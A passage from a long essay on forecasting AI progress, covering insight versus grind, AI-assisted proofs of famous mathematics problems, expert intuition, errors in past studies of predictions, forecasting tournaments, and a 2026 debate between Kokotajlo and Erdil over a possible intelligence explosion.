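This reasoning holds for the content of a discovery, but predicting its date requires much less knowledge. People can predict that someone will solve a problem without having the solution. Mathematicians who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem knew exactly what a proof had to establish, and they could have bet on a year without knowing how the proof would go. Popper showed that people can't know in advance what they will learn, but to rule out dates for the singularity, he would also have had to show that they can't estimate when they will learn it.

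The law fixes the date of an election, but the wait for a discovery depends on how many steps are left and how hard they are. People who don't yet have the solution usually know neither. This is a good reason to spread a forecast over many years, but not to refuse to make one.

### Work and insight

The remaining steps are much clearer for some goals than for others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where people can be confident that enough work and money will reach the goal, from insight, where they need an unexpected idea, though they treat the difference as one of degree. Managers can often estimate well how long grind will take, provided they are not working on the project themselves (Kahneman's textbook team would fit this pattern). Moore's law is the extreme case of grind. Engineers in many fields each run into problems nobody foresaw, but their combined progress averages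 out to a fairly steady curve.

Most forecasts that use Moore's law to date AI assume that once computers are fast enough, grind will produce the software. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees and thinks AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge. If he is right, Moore's law can't tell us when AI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues say that a forecaster who relies on grind has to argue that no insight is needed. They think the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it is one of the few for which this argument is convincing.

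In 2014, they used the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as their example of insight. They asked how anyone would predict when somebody would prove it. They wrote that if building AI was that hard, forecasts of its date would need much larger error bars.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. Riemann guessed that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly ½.

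In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a partial result along the way. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis itself.

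On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the zeros of the zeta function keep some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of that result as "complete science fiction". It was unclear how much closer the result brought a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, a question that Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, listed among those a mathematician might take up the next day.

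On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His timeline of the advances starts with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November. The proof consists of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

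Alpöge's account includes both insight and laborious work. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and Claude then made suggestions that left him "in awe", including how long the argument's central chain of constructions should be. But the two had worked together for months, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

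OpenAI's papers also mix insight and grind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits them with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to absorb. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his own favourite tricks had turned up in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Using a known trick in an unexpected place counts as insight when a person does it, but a system that knows most of the published tricks and can try hundreds of combinations may get the same result by grind. Whether a goal needs insight therefore depends partly on who or what is searching, which makes the distinction less useful for forecasting than it looked in 2014.

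### The forecasts for mathematics

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 their combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks that Grace and colleagues listed. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the next round took place in December 2024 and the median answer was about 2054. Probably only a fraction of the 1,580 people surveyed in that round answered this question, since each task in 2023 went to about 250 people.

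In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems, was solved that November.

| Forecast made | By | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI able to solve a Millennium-type problem: about 2050 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | The same: about 2054 |
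| 2025 | Median expert on the LEAP panel | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | Riemann hypothesis: 2040s |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis: 2035 |

The LEAP figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and Williams reports the superforecasters' figure. Mowshowitz, who gives the Metaculus dates, points out that many of the site's users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

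A forecast with a median of 2054 still allows for an early success. If the chance of success is the same each year until it happens, a median 30 years away implies about a 4.5% chance in the first two years, so that forecast alone could have been reasonable but unlucky. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the whole set, because nearly all the forecasters expected a much longer wait, even though they had different backgrounds and answered different questions over three years.

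Todd gives a reason for one of these misses. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering very hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Claude itself did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

People may now be overcorrecting. Within about a week of the proof, the probability a prediction market gave to someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

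### Wright, Rutherford and Szilard

People close to a discovery have misjudged how far off it was. In August 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright went home from Kitty Hawk discouraged because their new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. Wilbur told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur told this story himself in a speech in Paris in 1908 and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

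The brothers had no way to know in 1901 how large the obstacle was. Their failure could have had a cause that nobody would find for decades. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested model wings in it, and found that a standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used for more than a century, was about 50% too high. Once they had good data, the remaining work went quickly.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. He later recalled that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom.

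Rutherford was right about the methods he had in mind, since firing protons at atoms used far more energy than it released. Maynard was probably also right about the approaches Claude tried in August, but the proof came from a different one. When an expert says that no known method will work, that is good evidence about the known methods, but listeners can easily mistake it for a forecast that the goal is far away.

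Szilard could not have given a date either. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits, and in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction.

These stories are famous partly because the experts were too pessimistic. In many other cases, experts were too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. Power stations still don't run on fusion. Moving every expert's date earlier would therefore correct some errors and make others worse.

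### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used Wilbur Wright's mistake in an argument about warning signs. The essay starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in forms while smoke entered the room through a vent. 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10% reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, but when an alarm sounds they also know that everyone else knows, so they can leave without looking foolish.

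He argues that AGI may come without any such alarm. Researchers tend to judge how far off a goal is by whether they can see how to reach it with their current tools, so it may look distant until shortly before someone reaches it. The few who do see a way may not convince the rest. And because people rarely say beforehand what would change their minds, they can explain away each impressive result. If so, anyone who waits for general agreement that AGI is near may wait until it exists.

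The argument concerns how to interpret a lack of warning signs, and it gives no reason to think that AGI is close. If a warning would be fairly likely before AGI, its absence is still some evidence that AGI is not near. Suppose an agreed sign would have appeared by now in half of the cases where AGI is near and in 5% of the cases where it is far away. The sign's absence then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Its absence is uninformative only if the sign would be no more likely to appear in the near cases than in the far ones.

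The Riemann hypothesis is an awkward case for Yudkowsky, because he says people had named it in advance as a warning sign. After the proof, he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes the warning seriously, but thinks it possible that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". So far, the reaction fits the essay's claim that people will disagree about any sign, even one that some of them chose beforehand.

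### Many small discoveries

A forecaster who extends trends can reply that AGI may not depend on any single insight. If it needs many small discoveries, the lucky and unlucky ones should partly cancel out, as they did for Moore's law. Suppose it needs n discoveries, one after another, and each has a constant hazard and the same average wait. Then

standard deviation of the total wait / average total wait = 1/√n

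If progress depends on one discovery that takes 20 years on average, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from 2 to 46 years. If it depends on a hundred discoveries in sequence, each taking a fifth of a year on average, the average total is still 20 years, but the range shrinks to about 17½ to 22½ years.

The delays cancel out only if they are independent and the forecaster knows their average. If every step takes twice as long as expected, the total doubles to 40 years, however many steps there are. A single hard step can also bring back the uncertainty. If one of the hundred steps takes ten years on average, the standard deviation of the whole wait goes back up to about ten years.

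OpenAI's October release is a rough test of this reply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model, a rate of 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372, or about 234. Nobody could have said beforehand which problems would be among the 372. But if each problem had a 9% chance and the outcomes were independent, the total would usually be within about 20 of the expected 372. However, forecasters didn't know the rate. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, five times as high.

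The rate of discovery has also changed abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. A forecast based on mathematicians' past record would have missed it completely. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, gave more warning. By Todd's figures, AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The solutions may have come so suddenly because many open problems are similarly difficult, so a fairly steady rise in ability brought many of them within reach at almost the same time.

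Mathematics therefore partly supports the reply. Discoveries can arrive at a measurable rate, and a trend in ability can be a better guide than experts' sense that an idea is missing. But forecasters still had to guess what score would be enough to solve open problems, and most either guessed far too high or expected that no score would be enough. For AGI, they would have to make the same guess without a precise statement of the goal or a program that can check whether someone has reached it.

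## What expert intuition is worth without feedback

When forecasters guess how capable an AI must become to count as AGI, they mostly rely on expert intuition, a judgement that feels right even though the expert can't fully explain it. Some professionals have excellent intuition, but others are confident without it. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent much of their careers studying intuition, Klein its successes and Kahneman its failures. They began a joint project expecting to disagree on many points, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they came to agree on most of them, including when to trust intuition.

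### When intuition becomes skill

Klein's early research was on fire crew commanders, who have no time to list their options. He expected them to compare two, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. This worked because they had more than ten years of experience with fires. In another study, nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of warning signs, a few of which were the opposite of those in adults.

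Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Chess masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt as sure as before that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

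Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes skill if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is sound. Feedback alone isn't enough to build skill. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A roulette player, for example, sees the result of each bet within a minute, but ten thousand results won't help predict the next one.

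Even experts with some skill apply it inconsistently. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. He then built a formula for each clinician that predicted the clinician's diagnoses from the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Each formula contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own, so its advantage must have come from giving the same answer to the same case every time.

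### Dating AGI as a task

In the 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether experts had good judgement. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained that researchers who found poor judgement had mostly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found good judgement had studied fields such as physics. Shanteau listed the features of a task that help or prevent skill. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied a version of this list to AI forecasts. The right-hand column below updates the comparison.

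| Experts do better when | Dating AGI |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | AI systems change every few months |
| They judge things and not behaviour | The date depends on machines, but also on companies and governments |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about what AGI is and which evidence matters |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Computing power has been, but discoveries have not |
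| People expect some errors | They do |
| The task repeats | AGI arrives once, if at all |
| They get feedback | They get it only for nearer milestones |
| Objective analysis is possible | Benchmarks and trends allow some |
| The problem splits into parts | It does to some extent |
| Decision aids are common | A few models exist, and nobody can yet test them on this event |

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought only the tolerance of errors clearly favoured the forecasters. Benchmarks and models have since improved matters, but forecasters still get no feedback on the date itself. Someone who predicted in 1960 that AGI would come in 1980 had to wait twenty years to learn one thing about their forecasting, while a nurse on a busy ward might learn as much in a day.

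AI researchers get frequent feedback on their experiments, so a good researcher may have an excellent sense of which one will work next. But no researcher has a stored pattern for the arrival of AGI, because nobody has seen it happen. The illusion of validity is a particular danger here, since an intuition about 2040 can feel as reliable as one about next month's experiment.

Experts can disagree and still know more than other people, as when two doctors disagree about a diagnosis but both are much more likely than a passer-by to be right. So Armstrong and Sotala go too far when they argue that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from the training and experience and we should discount them. To find out whether AI experts know more than other people about dates, someone has to compare the two groups' forecasts.

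### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to make that comparison using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the middle of the range if they gave a range. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date uncorrected.

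The predictions often differed by fifty years, but they also clustered. Of the 95, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, whether the author was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s.

One explanation Armstrong and Sotala discuss for the cluster of predictions about twenty years off is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's current career. Predictors could also produce the cluster without that motive if they believed AI had the same chance of arriving each year, since the median date would then always be the same distance away. Either way, the cluster suggests that decades of AI research had taught the predictors little about how much work was left.

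The paper became known for another claim, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of the 62 predictions it counted as expert, 34% were for a date 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and so did a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed.

Even if these figures were correct, they would be weak evidence. In samples this small, chance can easily produce a difference of ten percentage points or hide a real one of that size. The graphs also show how far ahead people looked, not whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the experts might still be more accurate.

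### The misread column

The figures were wrong anyway. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The closest was a column labelled "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. It seems to have marked cases where an expert gave a date without further justification, or where a non-expert relied on experts. This label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

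An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date had therefore counted as a non-expert. The AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. By then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions.

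Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different. AGI researchers gave the earliest dates, and their forecasts were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. They may have known something the others didn't. It is at least as likely that people who think AGI is near are more willing to work on it, in which case they believed in early dates before they became experts.

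The correction removes the evidence that experts predict like laypeople, but it doesn't show that they predict better. A researcher's 2005 forecast that AI was 10 to 25 years away can't be proven wrong until 2030. Shanteau's list still gives reason to expect inaccurate dates from experts, and direct evidence of their accuracy has to come from forecasts about nearer events.

### Four questions from 2022

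In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI progress. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

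| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models caused all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated that progress was bound to miss all of them. The four results together are therefore little more evidence than one would be. If the outcomes had been independent, the specialists' figures would have given the whole set a probability of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000, which would have favoured the specialists by 65 to 1.

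Optimism about their own field may also explain part of the specialists' lead. Climate technology specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 320,000, and the real figure was 10,000. Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

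Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This is the comparison the misread column seemed to provide. It covers only events up to three years ahead, though, and most of them had nothing to do with AI.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions suited these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

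### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest invited its readers to forecast what AI would achieve in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. About three-quarters of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
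|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, given that the best score on FrontierMath had been 2% shortly before the survey and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. But some of the individual answers behind the median were careless. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, some people predicted more than 1.82, the estimated maximum average for the tasks. For Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' ability to attack computers.

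The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which was some months out of date. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old baseline, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one. Measured as a ratio, about half of the miss came from the outdated baseline and half from underestimating growth.

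The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for models helping to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI raised it. Shanteau's distinction between things and behaviour fits this pattern fairly well, since revenue, public opinion and official risk ratings depend on the behaviour of customers, voters and companies. But the forecasters also had much better data on the benchmarks.

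### The panel and its critic

LEAP panelists have stronger credentials than the AI Digest's readers. In the panel's April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

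The experts' answer was reasonable given the older data. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's rate for the longer record. Yet the median expert forecast an eight-hour horizon in 2030. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours in under nine months, by the autumn of 2027. Medians for two separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, and some panelists may have expected progress to slow down. Or they may have extended the trend to answer the question about December and relied on intuition for a horizon that sounded far away.

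Superforecasters put the eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the public in 2037.

Todd compared several groups in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a listener could have corrected for this by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

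Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he published an essay in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also scored his own forecasts, and they had been too slow as well. On the LEAP panel, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a score it had already passed by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, which he expected to reach six hours by the end of 2026.

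He gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he didn't know whether this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a score doubles in each period, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains signaled larger ones later. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved. Kahneman and Klein describe this kind of learning, which he could do because the results came back within months.

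The ranking partly reflects the period Todd chose. Company leaders habitually predict early dates, and anyone who does that will score well over 18 months of fast progress. A good score in a slow period would be much better evidence that they can tell when progress will be fast. Most of the forecasters who expected slower progress, including Todd, also correctly predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

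### What short-range accuracy says about distant dates

The evidence so far doesn't show that people who forecast the next year well also give the best dates for AGI. Epoch AI split the 2025 forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The group with later dates scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100. That result concerns risks rather than dates, but it involves the same problem of judging distant forecasts by near ones.

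A date for AGI depends on both the speed of progress and the distance left to travel, and short-range questions test only the speed. Two forecasters might agree about every benchmark for the coming year but disagree about what an AI with top scores on all of them could do. One thinks it could run a research laboratory. The other thinks it would still lack most of what a researcher does, and that supplying the rest will take decades. Their yearly forecasts would score the same, but their dates for AGI could remain thirty years apart. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree partly because Erdil puts less weight on benchmarks as a measure of progress towards HLMI.

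Another reason is that scores separate good forecasters very slowly. Suppose one person says 60% and another says 50% on a series of yes-or-no questions, and the first is perfectly calibrated. Each question then favours the first person by an average of

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.02

Odds of 20 to 1 in their favour require a total of ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 150 independent questions to reach. The 2022 tournament has resolved 38, and its AI questions were far from independent.

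A question about AGI can be even less informative. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and specialists said 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. A low probability estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of nine for years without anyone being able to show it.

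Debate hasn't settled such differences either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

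### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Experts who know each other's arguments well also disagree. On 27 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says they mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's estimate as around 20%, and Erdil himself says 10% to 20% over the next three years.

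Their dates are further apart than these probabilities suggest. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and Patel says he expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The gap comes partly from forecasting different milestones, since full automation covers much more than research, and partly from reporting medians. Erdil gives a fast route a chance of at most 20%, so his median has to come from the slower routes, and a moderate rise in that chance could bring it forward by many years.

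Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a software-only singularity. In that scenario, computing power stays fixed and the supply of outside data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use both more efficiently to design still better ones. To matter, this loop has to run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stalls, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably automate the research soon, that progress will then more likely than not speed up a lot, and that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will quickly disappear.

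Both men are describing the same model, Good's explosion with Yudkowsky's chain-reaction condition. The model shows what follows if the condition holds for long enough, but not how likely the condition is to hold that long. No one has observed AI systems doing all their own research with a fixed stock of chips, so each man has to judge how much to infer from partial evidence. Erdil introduces his figure with the word "maybe". Kokotajlo's team has a detailed simulation, but in August its members reached dates more than two years apart.

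Splitting the question into parts at least shows where forecasters rely on judgement. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave an 80% chance that AI will automate research in time. Kokotajlo would then need to put the chance of an explosion, given automation, above 62%, and Erdil would put it between 12% and 25%. Someone who wanted to change either man's mind could then look for evidence about what happens after automation instead of arguing about benchmarks. If the two also disagreed about automation, the evidence on AI's present contribution to research would matter more.

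A chance of 15% is odds of about 1 to 6, and 50% is even odds. A single piece of evidence that is six times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would therefore move someone from Erdil's position to the edge of Kokotajlo's. Both agree that the gap is not huge and that either probability is high enough to need a plan.

Erdil has already changed his views somewhat. When he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, their timelines were 2045 or later and they did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. Patel has changed his views more, and more quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that within three months he expected it by 2030. New evidence arrived during those months, including the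 solutions to famous problems in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. But Erdil had access to the same public evidence and drew a much weaker conclusion.

Both guests also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. He could be right about both and still be wrong about the explosion, since neither prediction tests whether improvements in software can speed up further improvements. Whether an explosion has happened by the end of 2028 will be a better test. If we take Erdil's probability of an explosion by then as 15% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's figure by about 3.3 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.7 to 1.

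## How people put a number on a threat they cannot picture

Kokotajlo and Erdil had thought about AI for years before they gave Patel their probabilities. Someone who answers a public survey about AI and human extinction may never have considered the question and has perhaps a minute to give a number. Analysts then treat that number as a credence. Psychologists have studied how people produce such numbers, usually by asking similar groups the same question in different ways.

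### An easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick used the term "attribute substitution" for judging something easy in place of something difficult. A person asked how probable an event is, for example, may instead judge how well it fits a familiar pattern and give that as the answer, usually without noticing the switch.

Some of the evidence comes from a 1973 experiment about an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, uncreative and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. People knew that few students took computer science at the time, but they thought it a likely field for Tom.

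When a threat has never happened, people often judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. In 1985 the psychologists Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students that a disease, which the researchers had made up, was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about harder ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them, while trying to imagine the hard symptoms made catching it seem less likely.

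Most people can picture an army of robots because they have seen one in a film, but few can picture companies and governments gradually handing over decisions until nobody can take them back. Someone who judges how likely a threat is by how easily they can picture it may overrate the robots and underrate the gradual loss of control, so their total estimate of the risk from AI could be too high or too low.

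### Detailed stories

In July 1982 Kahneman and Amos Tversky questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

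These estimates can't both be right, because a suspension of relations following an invasion is still a suspension of relations. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called the error the conjunction fallacy. Students also made this error, estimating on average a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

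Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. The analysts who read about the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. In another experiment, the same people saw all the options. In October 1980, 93 people imagined that the tennis player Björn Borg had reached the next Wimbledon final, and ranked four possible results by likelihood. Borg had just won the title five times running, and 72% of them thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The following summer he won the first set and lost the match, the result they had ranked least likely on average.

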